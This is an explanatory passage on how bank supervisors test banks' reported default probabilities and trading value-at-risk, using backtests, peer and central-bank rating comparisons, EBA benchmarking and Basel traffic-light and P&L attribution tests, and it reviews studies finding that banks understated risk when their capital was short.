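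Germany adopted the Basel II rules in 2007. Of the 1,603 banks in the study, 45 applied to use the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, and they accounted for about half of the loans. These banks could not move all their lending to IRB at once, because supervisors had to approve the model for each portfolio, and a bank had to have used the model internally for at least three years. The transfer could take up to five years, and banks could not move individual loans into or out of a portfolio.

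For several years, the same bank therefore had some loans with capital requirements determined by its PDs and others that still had fixed risk weights. It reported PDs for both, and Behn and colleagues compared these with defaults over the following year, for 2008 to 2012.

The PDs on loans already under the IRB approach were too low in every year. They averaged 1.8%, while annual default rates ran from 2.1% to 3.0%. On loans still waiting to move to it, the average PD was 2.6% and default rates ran from 1.9% to 2.6%, so those PDs were about right at first and then slightly too high. Germany went through a recession and a recovery in this period, but the recession alone doesn't explain the difference, because it should have made PDs on the waiting loans too low as well.

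The two groups could still have contained different kinds of company. Behn and colleagues therefore looked at companies that borrowed from two of these banks at once, when only one bank had moved its loan to the IRB approach. A PD describes the borrower and not the loan, so both banks were estimating the same probability. For the same company in the same year, the PD used to set capital requirements was 22% to 29% lower than the other bank's PD. At the median PD of 0.38%, correcting an error of that size would raise the capital requirement by 12.5% to 17.5%.

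Differences among the IRB loans pointed to the same motive. Banks with less capital to spare gave the same company a lower PD than better-capitalised banks did. The understatement was also largest among the safest borrowers, where a lower PD saves the most capital. In the quarter of loans with the lowest PDs, the average PD was 0.06% and the default rate was 0.53%. Honest errors would produce some of this pattern, because loans whose PDs were mistakenly low would tend to fall in that group. But such errors should also have made the PDs too high in the group with the highest PDs, and defaults exceeded the PDs there too, by a factor of 1.2.

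Banks also charged more for the IRB loans, at an average interest rate of 8.8% compared with 7.9% for the others. The rate was higher even when the borrower was the same company. Behn and colleagues conclude that the banks knew these loans were riskier than their PDs implied. This evidence is suggestive, but they had to infer the interest rates from repayment patterns and company accounts, and could do so for only 11,759 yearly observations. A bank may also charge more because it has a stronger bargaining position or higher costs.

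The larger errors were on new lending. By 2010, PDs on IRB loans granted in the year after the reform understated defaults by about one percentage point more than PDs on those granted in the year before. Banks do not seem to have achieved the lower PDs by changing their estimates for existing loans, since a loan's PD did not change significantly when it moved to the IRB approach. Behn and colleagues suspect that loan officers stopped entering unfavourable impressions of borrowers into the model, but say they are not describing fraud. Another possibility is that banks moved portfolios early when the model happened to give low PDs. That would still reduce capital below the intended level, even if nobody deliberately lowered a PD.

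Behn and colleagues also estimated that using default rates in place of the reported PDs would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of the IRB loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%. About 70% of the increase came from the group with the lowest PDs. The estimate is rough and may be too high, because the rules require a long-run average and the default rates came from five years that included a recession. The comparison of two banks' PDs for the same company is stronger evidence because it does not have this weakness.

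### Losses and risk weights at larger banks

Two other studies are kinder to the banks. They look at whole banks rather than individual grades or borrowers, and neither tests PDs directly.

*Banks’ credit loss forecasts* (Birn, Corrias and colleagues, 2023), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, compared expected losses with actual ones at 65 large international banks. The banks had reported their expected losses (PD times loss given default, or LGD) confidentially to the Basel Committee between 2008 and 2022. The researchers measured actual losses by the charges for bad loans and securities in the banks' published accounts.

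Researchers found that the banks expecting the largest losses generally had them. In a typical year, the rank correlation between expected and actual losses was 66%, where 100% would mean the two orders were identical. The relationship disappeared in 2021, when governments were supporting borrowers through the pandemic. Differences in expected losses explained 69% of the differences in actual losses between banks.

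Expected losses barely predicted how a bank's actual losses changed over time, explaining about 4% of the variation within a bank. Changes in expected and actual losses had a statistically significant positive correlation at only six of 60 banks. Much of this is intentional, since the PDs are meant to be long-run averages. But the errors were partly predictable, as actual losses tended to exceed expected ones after a bank had been unusually profitable or when credit in its country had grown quickly relative to the economy. Capital rules compensate by requiring banks to be able to absorb far more than the expected loss. At the median bank, losses from 2009 to 2022 came to 8% of the resources that the rules required for absorbing them.

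The level of expected losses also looked about right on average, but this is weak evidence that the PDs were accurate. Because LGD is set for a downturn, an accurate PD should give an expected loss somewhat above the actual loss in normal times. An LGD that is too high can also offset a PD that is too low. The two sets of data also cover different assets, since the accounts include loans outside the IRB approach and leave out undrawn credit lines. Because of such mismatches, Birn and colleagues say they cannot tell whether some banks' forecasts are biased.

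In *Risk and Risk Weights*, a working paper from Denmark's central bank, Korsgaard (2019) examined whether banks with higher average risk weights hold riskier assets. He used three measures of risk. The first was the credit losses that 48 banks projected in the EBA's 2018 stress test, in which banks estimate how they would fare in a severe recession. Risk weights explained more than half of the differences between banks' projected losses. But the banks made these projections themselves, often with the same models that produced their risk weights, or similar ones, so this measure is not independent evidence. Korsgaard acknowledges that both figures could contain the same errors.

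For his second measure, Korsgaard estimated how much the value of each bank's assets moves by multiplying the volatility of its share price by its ratio of equity to assets. Among 114 listed European banks between 2008 and 2018, those with more volatile assets had higher risk weights, and asset volatility explained about 35% of the variation. He had not expected this, since most earlier research was critical of risk weights, including a 2016 draft of the German study that he cites. At a given volatility, though, banks using internal models had risk weights about six percentage points lower than banks using fixed weights.

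The third measure, what banks later set aside for bad loans, is the closest to a backtest. At banks with internal models, risk weights explained only about 6% of the variation in these provisions a year ahead, while the volatility measure explained 23%. At banks with fixed risk weights, the figures were 14% and 11%. Korsgaard found that the cruder fixed weights predicted losses better than the internal models, which are meant to be more sensitive to risk. The two groups contain different sorts of bank, so the comparison does not prove that internal models made the predictions worse.

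### How the results fit together

These findings conflict less than they seem to. Ratings can be too low at every bank and still do well on most of the tests, as an invented example shows. Three banks each report a PD 30% below their long-run default rate, and there are two mild years for every bad one.

| Bank | Long-run default rate | Reported PD | Default rate in a mild year | Default rate in a bad year |
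|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| B | 2.0% | 1.4% | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| C | 4.0% | 2.8% | 2.0% | 8.0% |

The reported PDs put the banks in exactly the right order, so a test of ranking would show no problem. A single year of defaults wouldn't reveal the understatement either, because the banks look cautious in a mild year, and in a bad year even accurate long-run averages would have been too low. A checker would need default rates over the whole cycle or, as in the German study, a PD estimated by another lender that saves no capital by reporting a low figure.

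An average can hide the banks whose PDs are too low, as it did for European small-business loans. The studies also cover different loans in different periods. The German data begin just after the IRB approach arrived and end in 2012. The EBA data start in 2017, and supervisors conducted a large review of European banks' models between 2016 and 2020. That review may have led banks to raise their PDs, although none of these studies tests this. The German results are good evidence that banks reported lower PDs when those PDs began to determine capital, but much weaker evidence about the size of any understatement today. For small-business loans in the EU, the more recent data suggest that PDs are adequate at most banks and too low at a minority. The size of that minority depends heavily on the correlations one assumes.

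### Portfolios that rarely default

All of these backtests rely on counting defaults. Trading losses can be checked daily, but a bank may lend for years to governments or very large companies without a single default. The absence of defaults still limits how high the true default rate could plausibly be.

If each borrower has the same chance p of defaulting in a year, and defaults are independent, the probability of no defaults among n borrowers is (1 − p)^n. The highest p that remains compatible with a clean record, at the usual 5% limit, is the one for which

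(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3 / n

This upper bound of 3/n has 95% confidence, meaning that a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time if the true rate were higher.

| Borrowers observed for a year, none defaulting | Exact upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
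| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The lowest PD that the Basel II rules allowed for a company was 0.03%. To support that figure from default records alone, a bank would need to observe 10,000 borrowers for a year without a default, or 1,000 for ten years if the years could be treated as independent. A bank with 200 such borrowers and no defaults in a year can rule out only default rates above about 1.5%. If it reports a PD of 0.1%, it should expect no defaults in 82% of years, but even with a true PD of 1% it would have none in 13% of years. A single default among n borrowers raises the upper bound on the default rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

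Correlation also weakens the bound, because a year without defaults may only mean that the economy did well. With an asset correlation of 5%, a clean year among 1,000 borrowers rules out only PDs above about 0.55%, compared with 0.3% if defaults are independent. The 3/n rule is therefore the most favourable reading of a clean record, both for loans and for rare harms from AI systems. Some methods for these portfolios use the same calculation to set the PD, choosing a cautious value that the default record cannot rule out. A bank with less evidence then needs more capital, and its PD falls only as clean years accumulate.

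## Comparing ratings of the same or similar borrowers

Large companies usually borrow from several banks, and each bank estimates the same company's probability of default (PD). A supervisor with too few defaults to test these estimates against can compare them with each other instead. The supervisor can do this as soon as the banks report, without waiting a year for defaults. But the comparison only shows whether a bank gives its borrowers lower PDs than other raters do, and all of the raters could be wrong.

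### Matching the borrowers

The checker first has to make sure that the two banks are rating the same borrower. One bank may have lent to a parent company and the other to a subsidiary that the parent has no duty to rescue, and the two can have quite different probabilities of default. The ratings must also come from the same date and use the same definition of default. If one bank reviewed the company in March and the other in November, they probably worked from different financial accounts.

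Loan terms can also create false gaps. The rules sometimes let a bank take account of a guarantor's strength, so the checker should compare estimates that leave out any guarantee. LGD is harder to compare because it depends on the collateral, who gets repaid first and how well the bank recovers money.

In this invented example, three banks rate the same four companies, and the median of their PDs is the benchmark.

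| Company | Bank A | Bank B | Bank C | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| X | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Y | 1.5% | 2.1% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Z | 3.4% | 3.2% | 4.0% | 3.4% |

On average, Bank A's PDs are 0.2 percentage points below the median and Bank B's are equal to it. Comparing the average PDs of their whole loan books would not have shown this, since a bank with safer customers should have a lower average. Matching borrowers removes the effect of having different customers, because the checker only compares the banks' PDs for the same company.

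Four companies are too few to conclude that Bank A's ratings are generally low. Its gaps range from −0.5 to zero, and their average has a standard error of about 0.11 points, so chance could easily produce an average gap of that size. If the same pattern held over 40 independent cases, the standard error would be about 0.03 and chance would be a poor explanation.

The median is also a flawed outside signal because it includes the rating that the checker is testing. If only Banks A and B had lent to company W, the median would be 0.5%. Bank A's gap would then be −0.1 points, although its PD is 0.2 points below Bank B's. The checker can avoid this by comparing each bank's PD with the median of the other banks' PDs.

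### Thinly capitalised banks in American syndicates

Syndicated loans suit this check well because several banks fund the same loan on the same terms. Simon Firestone and Marcelo Rezende used such loans in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (2013). According to Plosser and Santos, they found systematic differences in estimates of loss given default (LGD), so some banks tended to expect larger losses than others on the same loans if the borrower defaulted. This could reflect real differences in how well banks recover their money. Firestone and Rezende also had data for only one point in time, so they could not see whether a bank's ratings moved with its capital.

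Plosser and Santos could follow banks over time because US supervisors have, since 2009, required banks adopting the Basel II rules to report their own risk estimates every quarter for syndicated loans of at least $20 million. The data covered 15 very large banks and 7,569 borrowers from 2010 to 2013. For each loan, Plosser and Santos compared each bank's estimated probability of default (PD) with the median PD reported for that loan.

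The bank with the lowest ratings was on average 25% below the median, and the bank with the highest was 69% above it. In percentage points, the range was from 0.32 below to 0.47 above. For at least half the observations, only one or two banks reported a PD. When two did, each bank's distance from the median is half the distance between the two PDs, so these figures probably understate how much the banks disagreed.

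Banks with less capital tended to report lower PDs. For the same borrower, a bank with a Tier 1 ratio one percentage point lower tended to report a PD about 0.07 points lower. LGDs showed no relationship with capital. Tier 1 ratios and other bank characteristics explained about 2% of the differences on individual loans but about a third of the differences between whole portfolios, where much of the random disagreement about particular companies averages out.

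These differences affect how much capital banks must hold. Plosser and Santos calculated that lowering the PD of an average loan in their sample from 1.5% to 0.8% would reduce its capital requirement by about 20%. They estimated that a difference of a full percentage point, about the largest they saw between the portfolios of weakly and strongly capitalised banks, could change the requirement by up to a third.

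### Why thin capital suggests a motive

Low PDs reduce a bank's risk-weighted assets and so raise its Tier 1 ratio. This effect alone would have made the banks with low PDs look better capitalised than their peers, but they looked worse capitalised. Learning from losses would also have linked low capital to high PDs, because a bank's losses would reduce its capital and then lead it to raise its PDs.

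Another possibility is that badly run banks have both little capital and bad models. Plosser and Santos reply that incompetence should make PDs too high for some borrowers and too low for others, rather than consistently low. This argument is less convincing, because a model built on too few bad years would give PDs that are too low for nearly every borrower.

A more serious alternative is that some banks are relaxed about risk, so they hold little capital and are sincerely optimistic about their customers. Plosser and Santos tested this by comparing each bank with itself over time. When a bank's capital ratio was lower, its PDs were also lower relative to other lenders', which a permanent difference in attitude cannot explain.

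Banks also choose which syndicates to join, and they may join those whose borrowers they think are safe. The relationship between PDs and capital remained after adjusting for the share of available loans that each bank joined. It also remained when only lead banks were considered, just after a loan was made. Lead banks have reasons to take part whatever PD they assign, because they earn fees and have a relationship with the borrower. Among these banks, PDs fell by 0.11 points for each point by which capital was below the level expected for a bank of that kind, compared with 0.06 points in the full sample.

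The relationship was stronger for companies without publicly traded shares, where the bank has more room for judgement, and for loans that were large relative to the rest of the bank's portfolio. It was also stronger for risky borrowers, but this is weaker evidence. If a bank understates every PD by 20%, it reports a PD of 0.5% as 0.4% and a PD of 5% as 4%, so the gap in percentage points grows with risk whatever the motive.

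Plosser and Santos also compared banks' reported PDs with the interest rates they charged. If a bank sets rates using what it believes about a borrower but reports something else to its supervisor, its reported PDs should predict those rates poorly. PDs from banks with less capital did explain less of the variation in interest rates, but only eight banks had enough loans for this analysis.

Some innocent explanations remain possible. A change of management could make a bank less cautious about both its capital and its ratings, and comparing the bank with its own past would not rule this out. Some of the banks were also still in a trial period in which their PDs did not yet determine their capital, though Plosser and Santos argue that these banks already had a reason to develop models that would later give favourable results. The data cover thousands of loans but only 15 banks, which is a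 small sample for a claim about how banks behave.

The journal version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), reports the same main pattern. Neither version shows that the low PDs were wrong, since the weaker banks could have been accurate and their peers too cautious. The German backtest by Behn and colleagues provides some of the missing evidence, because it found that the PDs that determined capital were below the default rates that followed.

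### Trading risk and German loan ratings

The German credit register allows the same kind of comparison, because it records the PDs that different banks assign to the same company. Tobias Berg and Philipp Koziol studied the consistency of German banks' ratings in *An Analysis of the Consistency of Banks' Internal Ratings* (2017). *A comprehensive view on risk reporting* (Abbassi and Schmidt, 2018) cites it among the studies showing that banks save capital by reporting lower risk.

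Abbassi and Schmidt examined whether the risk in a bank's trading affects the PDs it assigns to its borrowers. A bank needs capital for both trading and lending, so when its trading becomes riskier, it has a motive to lower its borrowers' PDs and so reduce the capital it needs for lending. A manufacturer's chance of default does not depend on how much risk its bank takes in the bond market, so if PDs vary with trading risk, something other than the borrower is affecting them.

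The study covered 38 banks on the IRB approach and 17,339 borrowers that at least two of them had rated, from 2008 to 2012. Banks with more trading risk reported lower PDs. The difference was only 0.03 percentage points for each standard deviation of trading risk, but it reduced the risk weight by about 3.6 points, because most of these PDs were low and the capital formula is very sensitive to small changes at low PDs. The effect was larger at the banks with the least capital and smaller for borrowers with more public information.

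The low PDs appeared only at banks using the advanced version of the IRB approach. Abbassi and Schmidt suggest that banks wanting more discretion may have chosen that version, in which case the version did not cause the low PDs.

They do not accuse the banks of abusing their models. Supervisors had approved the models, and the rules left the banks some choices, including how strongly their ratings should follow the economic cycle. A bank can follow the rules and still pick the method that gives the lower risk estimate. Whether it broke a rule makes little difference to someone who relies on its capital ratio.

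### Central banks' own ratings

Other lenders' ratings are an imperfect check because those lenders also save capital by reporting low probabilities of default. Several central banks in the euro area produce their own ratings of companies and do not have this incentive. *Overview of central banks' in-house credit assessment systems in the euro area* (Auria, Bingmer and colleagues, 2021) describes how these ratings work.

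Commercial banks must pledge collateral to borrow from the Eurosystem, which consists of the European Central Bank and the national central banks of the euro countries. This collateral can include loans to companies, so somebody has to judge whether those companies are creditworthy. The in-house systems do this without relying on rating agencies. They are especially useful to small and medium-sized banks, whose loans to small companies are not normally acceptable as collateral in private markets. Common Eurosystem requirements cover the estimation of probabilities of default, the data, the balance between statistical models and analysts' judgement, and the monitoring of results.

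A central bank has good reason to avoid ratings that understate risk. If a bank fails to repay it, the central bank may have to recover its money from the pledged loans. But it is not entirely neutral. Auria and colleagues count a wider pool of collateral among the benefits of these systems, and generous ratings would widen it further. Central bank analysts may also use the same company accounts as the commercial banks, so both could miss the same hidden debts.

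*Corporate loans, banks' internal risk estimates and central bank collateral* (Calza, Hey and colleagues, 2021) compared commercial banks' and central banks' ratings of the same borrowers. Across all the corporate loans that both had rated, the commercial banks were more cautious on average. That average alone shows no sign of underreporting.

The result was reversed for loans that banks had actually pledged as collateral, which the commercial banks rated significantly less cautiously than the central banks did, particularly when the loans were large. A favourable rating is worth more on such a loan because it can make the loan acceptable as collateral or let the bank borrow more against it.

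The overall average can hide this. In an invented example, a bank has 1,000 loans that a central bank has also rated, and it has pledged 100 of them.

| | Loans | Average size | Bank's PD | Central bank's PD | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not pledged | 900 | €1 million | 1.5% | 1.3% | +0.2 |
| Pledged | 100 | €10 million | 0.3% | 0.6% | −0.3 |
| All, each loan counted once | 1,000 | €1.9 million | 1.38% | 1.23% | +0.15 |
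| All, weighted by size | 1,000 | €1.9 million | 0.87% | 0.93% | −0.06 |

The bank's probabilities of default (PDs) on the pledged loans are half the central bank's, but its average PD over all loans is higher because 90% of the loans are not pledged. When loans are weighted by size, the bank's average is lower than the central bank's, because the pledged loans are few but large. The weighted averages differ by only 0.06 points, however, which doesn't show how low the bank's PDs are on the loans the central bank is relying on.

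A checker should therefore calculate the gap separately for the ratings that are worth most to the bank. It is best to choose these groups before seeing the results, because if a loan book is divided in enough ways, some group will show a worrying gap by chance.

The reversal does not prove that banks lowered the ratings of loans they wanted to pledge. Suppose four companies each have a true PD of 0.4%. The bank rates two of them at 0.3% and two at 0.5%. The central bank independently makes errors of the same size, rating one company in each pair at 0.3% and the other at 0.5%. Both raters average 0.4%, and neither is biased. If the central bank accepts only loans that the bank rates at 0.4% or better, the bank can pledge only loans to the two companies it rates at 0.3%. The central bank's average for those two companies is 0.4%, so the bank's ratings look 0.1 percentage points too low.

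A checker can separate this selection effect from underreporting by comparing pledged and unpledged loans that have the same bank rating. If banks were only selecting on their own ratings, the gap should be about the same in both groups. It would also help to check whether the bank lowered a loan's PD shortly before pledging it while the central bank's rating stayed the same.

Calza and colleagues also found that a shortage of liquidity, meaning cash or assets that a bank can quickly turn into cash, partly explained the less cautious ratings, but the amount of capital did not. This fits a motive to underreport risk in order to pledge loans, because pledging a loan gets a bank cash and doesn't increase its capital. However, a bank that needs cash also has the strongest reason to search its books for companies it happens to rate favourably. The result therefore makes underreporting more plausible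 but doesn't rule out selection.

Selection would be a problem for the central bank even without underreporting. In the example with four companies, the central bank ends up with loans that the bank rates at a PD of 0.3% but whose true PD is 0.4%. A lender should expect PD ratings to be too low on average if the party that provides them also chooses the collateral.

### Comparing similar borrowers across Europe

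Households and small companies often borrow from only one bank, so most loans have no second rating. For these loans, supervisors have to compare ratings of similar borrowers. The EBA's *Report on the 2025 Credit Risk Benchmarking Exercise* (2026) does this for 99 banks, using each bank's average PD for a type of lending, weighted by loan size. The table shows PDs at the end of 2024 for banks using the advanced IRB approach. The last two columns compare them with the PDs those banks use in their accounts.

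| Type of lending | PD, 10th percentile of banks | PD, median | PD, 90th percentile | Accounting PD as a share of regulatory PD, median | Same share, middle half of banks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies, excluding small and medium-sized | 0.94% | 1.73% | 2.65% | 81% | 56–112% |
| Small and medium-sized companies | 1.01% | 2.24% | 3.67% | 79% | 55–112% |
| Household mortgages | 0.37% | 0.76% | 1.40% | 63% | 44–91% |
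| Credit cards and similar credit | 0.42% | 1.37% | 3.70% | 90% | 51–111% |

Banks' PDs moved closer together between 2015 and 2025. Among 40 banks that reported corporate loans throughout, the interval containing nearly all of their average PDs narrowed from 3.5 percentage points to 2.5. (The EBA says this interval contains 95% of the banks, but the widest range it measured, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, contains 90%.) The middle half of the banks stayed about as far apart as before, so the change came from banks at the extremes moving towards the rest. The EBA suggests that regulators' and supervisors' efforts to make banks' methods more alike may have caused this.

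Some spread is legitimate because banks have different customers. To see how much of it reflected risk, the EBA divided banks into four groups according to their average default rate over ten years. PDs generally rose from one group to the next, as they should. But for corporate loans, the two groups with the lowest default rates had very similar PDs. Even where the groups' typical PDs clearly differed, many banks in one group had the same PDs as banks in the next.

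The EBA concludes that differences in default history do not seem to explain the whole spread. It plans to investigate other possible causes, such as how many years of data each bank uses and the safety margins it adds. Past defaults are also an imperfect measure of current risk, since a bank's mix of customers may have changed during those ten years. Some overlap would therefore remain even if every PD were accurate.

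The accounting PDs are only a partly independent check, because each bank produces both figures. The bank also gains from keeping both low, since a low accounting PD reduces provisions for bad loans and raises reported profit. Close agreement between them is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

The floors and safety margins in regulatory PDs should make them higher than accounting PDs, but the EBA found that the accounting PD was higher in about a quarter of cases. At the 90th percentile of banks, the accounting PD for companies was about 1.75 times the regulatory one. Accounting PDs react more to current conditions, so a downturn could explain this. If a bank's accounting PD stayed higher in good years too, the supervisor would have reason to ask why the bank expected more defaults in its accounts than in its capital calculation.

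### Why agreement among banks is not accuracy

An error that all banks share has no effect on the spread between their estimates. A narrower spread could mean that banks are making smaller individual errors, that their customers have become more alike, or that banks have stopped reporting real differences. Suppose one bank's customers have a true PD of 1% and another's have 3%, and both banks report 1.5%. The spread is zero, but the first bank's estimate is 0.5 percentage points too high and the second's is 1.5 points too low.

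Recent retail lending shows how a shared error could grow. The EBA found that default rates had been rising since 2022 on most types of retail loan, and that in some cases PDs had risen less. Some delay is normal because long-run averages react slowly, but the banks' margin of safety may be shrinking. If PDs fall behind at most banks at once, comparing the banks with each other will not reveal it. The EBA's comparison of PDs with actual defaults is better evidence of accuracy. On average, PDs were above the ten-year default rate for every type of lending, though some banks' PDs could still be too low.

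Peer comparison can also change what banks report. Plosser and Santos liken it to John Maynard Keynes's imaginary newspaper contest, in which readers win by picking the faces that other readers will find prettiest. A bank that expects trouble for differing from other lenders may report the PD it thinks they will report. If it learns privately that a borrower is losing its main customer, it has a reason to leave that out of the rating. Supervisors could make copying harder by keeping the benchmark secret until the banks have reported, but a bank that reports every year can still aim for last year's median.

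## Testing against trading losses and market prices

Backtesting loans means waiting for defaults, and comparing lenders can miss an error they all share. Financial markets provide evidence much faster. A bank's trading desks make or lose money every day, so a supervisor can compare the risk the bank reported in advance with the loss that followed. Prices also give some indication of how risky investors consider a borrower or the bank itself.

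### Counting the bad days

Banks rate their trading risk with value-at-risk (VaR), the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only 1% of days. A bank with a VaR of €10 million should lose more than that on two or three of the roughly 250 trading days in a year, and each such day is called an exception.

Under the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, supervisors count the exceptions over 250 days and put the bank in a green, amber or red zone. The zone determines a multiplier on the capital requirement that the bank's model calculates.

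| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 |
| 5 | Amber | 1.70 |
| 6 | Amber | 1.76 |
| 7 | Amber | 1.83 |
| 8 | Amber | 1.88 |
| 9 | Amber | 1.92 |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 |

A fifth exception raises the multiplier by about 13%, and a tenth brings the total increase to about 33%. In the red zone, the supervisor may also forbid the bank to use the model. According to *Banks' Next Top Model* (Sizova, 2022), these penalties are too weak to deter misreporting.

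The bank counts exceptions in two ways and reports the higher number. One count uses the day's actual result, including trades made that day. The other uses the hypothetical gain or loss if the bank had kept the previous evening's positions unchanged. Both leave out fees, since steady fee income could hide trading losses. A day also counts as an exception if the bank cannot produce a result or a VaR for it.

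The bank does not control the market movements behind these results, but it values its own positions. It has little room for judgement when valuing a widely traded share, but it may be able to delay recognising a loss on a complicated contract that nobody has traded for weeks.

### How often the traffic light is wrong

The zones come from the same binomial calculation that supervisors use for defaults. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* gives the probability of each number of exceptions for an accurate model and for several inaccurate ones. The second column below adds how far VaR would have to be understated to produce each error rate if daily results were normally distributed.

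| Share of days on which losses stay within VaR | VaR too low by | Expected exceptions | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 0% | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 12% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 19% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 25% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 29% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

An accurate model has five or more exceptions in about 11% of years. A model that covers only 98% of days has twice as many exceptions as it should, yet it stays in the green zone about 44% of the time. Moving the boundary would reduce one of these errors and increase the other, so the Committee chose three zones instead of a single pass mark. In the amber zone, a bank can present further evidence that its model is sound.

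All of these probabilities assume that exceptions are independent, but like defaults they tend to cluster, because market turmoil can last for weeks.

The count also ignores the size of a loss. A bank with a VaR of €10 million that loses €11 million on each of five days enters the amber zone, while a bank with the same VaR that loses €200 million on a single day stays green. Capital rules now use expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases, which accounts for size. The backtest still uses one-day VaR, because trading positions change so much over longer periods that a comparison would mean little. A good result is therefore only indirect evidence that expected shortfall is accurate.

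### Exceptions at banks short of capital

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses exceptions to test whether banks under-report their trading risk when capital is scarce. Exceptions suit this test because their frequency should not depend on how much risk a bank takes. If a bank doubles its positions, its VaR should also double, and its losses should still exceed VaR on 1% of days.

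The data came from the public filings of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe, and covered 497 quarterly observations of VaRs and exceptions from 2002 to 2013. An accurate VaR would produce about 0.63 exceptions a quarter. The average was 0.54 over the whole period, but it was 0.09 in 2002–2006, 1.52 in 2007–2009 and 0.15 in 2010–2013. VaRs were too high in the calm years and much too low in the financial crisis.

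Begley and colleagues then compared each bank with itself at other times, adjusting for whatever affected all banks in the same quarter. When a bank's ratio of equity to assets was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter, it had on average 1.17 more exceptions during that quarter. They used this ratio instead of the regulatory capital ratios because VaR affects the regulatory ratios, which could have created a misleading link between capital and exceptions.

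By their estimate, a bank in this position was reporting a VaR about 20% too low, which would cut its capital requirement for trading risk by a fifth. A rough calculation gives nearly the same answer. Adding 1.17 exceptions to the expected 0.63 makes 1.80 in 63 trading days, or 2.9% of days instead of 1%. If daily results are normally distributed, losses exceed 1.90 standard deviations on 2.9% of days and 2.33 standard deviations on 1% of days, so the reported VaR would be about 18% too low.

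An alternative explanation is that some banks were unprepared for the crisis, so they lost capital while their models failed. To separate this from underreporting, Begley and colleagues used the boundary between the green and amber zones. A bank just below the boundary has a strong reason to avoid more exceptions, since crossing it brings extra scrutiny and a higher multiplier. A bank already above it has less to lose by reporting a low VaR. But the quality of banks' models should not change abruptly there.

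They grouped banks by their number of exceptions over the previous three quarters. Banks with three or fewer, which could expect to stay in the green zone, averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter, while those with four to eight averaged 2.38. After adjusting for the period, the bank and its equity, the difference shrinks to a little over one exception. They found no meaningful effect at artificial boundaries elsewhere on the scale, which supports their interpretation. But the higher group had only 24 observations, so a few banks could have strongly influenced the result.

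Reported VaRs also responded less to recent stock market volatility when a bank had little equity, though this result was only weakly significant. These banks may have used their freedom in choosing volatility assumptions to keep VaR down.

Most of the effect comes from the crisis. In the quarter after Lehman Brothers collapsed, one standard deviation less equity was associated with 4.35 more exceptions. When Begley and colleagues excluded mid-2007 to the end of 2009 and compared each bank with itself, they could no longer distinguish the effect from zero. Banks may underreport mainly when raising capital is hardest, or the worst-hit banks may have held assets that kept deteriorating faster than their models adjusted. The main result held when the researchers excluded 2007 or the Lehman quarter, and when they adjusted for banks' exposure to mortgage securities. Banks therefore quite likely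 underreported in the crisis, but the study is not good evidence that they do so in ordinary times.

### Checking what the model leaves out

A bank can pass the traffic-light test with a model that ignores some of its risks, as long as those risks cause no large losses that year. The newer trading rules therefore add a profit and loss attribution test for each trading desk. Over 250 days, it compares the daily gain or loss that the risk model produces from market movements with the hypothetical result from the traffic-light test. The bank calculates the hypothetical result with the pricing systems that produce its reported profits, but the result differs from the profit it books because it excludes trades made during the day.

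Suppose a trading desk owns one company's bonds, but its risk model includes only general interest rates. If the company announces bad news, the bonds fall in price and the pricing system records a loss, but the model shows almost none. Over a year of such days, the two sets of figures diverge.

The test compares the two series using two statistics. The Spearman correlation measures how closely they agree in ranking the days from worst to best. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap, across all amounts, between the share of days on which one series is at or below an amount and the share on which the other is.

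| Zone | Spearman correlation | | Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | above 0.80 | and | below 0.09 |
| Red | below 0.70 | or | above 0.12 |
| Amber | anything else | | |

A desk in the red zone has to use the standardised approach, in which regulators set the formula. A desk also has to use it if it has more than 12 exceptions in a year at the usual 99% level, or more than 30 at a 97.5% level.

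The second measure is necessary because the correlation doesn't reflect the size of gains and losses. A model that halves every gain and loss still ranks the days perfectly, but with normally distributed results its Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic would be about 0.16, well into the red zone. But the thresholds are fairly loose. If every modelled gain and loss were 30% too small, the statistic would be about 0.085 and the desk would stay in the green zone. A VaR that was also 30% too low would lead to about 13 exceptions a year, just over the desk's limit, so the exception count has a reasonable chance of revealing errors that the attribution test misses.

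The test can show that a risk model is too simple for the desk's positions, but it is not a full cross-check because both figures come from the bank.

### Where the trading rules stand

These tests are part of the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, the newest Basel rules on trading risk, which the main jurisdictions have adopted at different speeds.

After postponing the rules by two years, the European Commission adopted temporary changes in June 2026, including a multiplier to offset increases in banks' capital requirements. The changes were to apply for three years from 1 January 2027 unless the European Parliament or the Council objected, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks*. Permanent reforms were still under discussion in late 2026. Wilkes (2026) reports in *EBA could release FRTB recommendations before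 year-end* that they may alter the attribution test.

In the United Kingdom, most of the final Basel rules take effect on 1 January 2027, but those for internal models of trading risk take effect on 1 January 2028, according to HM Treasury. In June 2026, the Prudential Regulation Authority proposed lengthening the attribution test's monitoring period from one year to three, according to MLex's *UK prudential watchdog sets out plans for market risk internal model approach* (2026).

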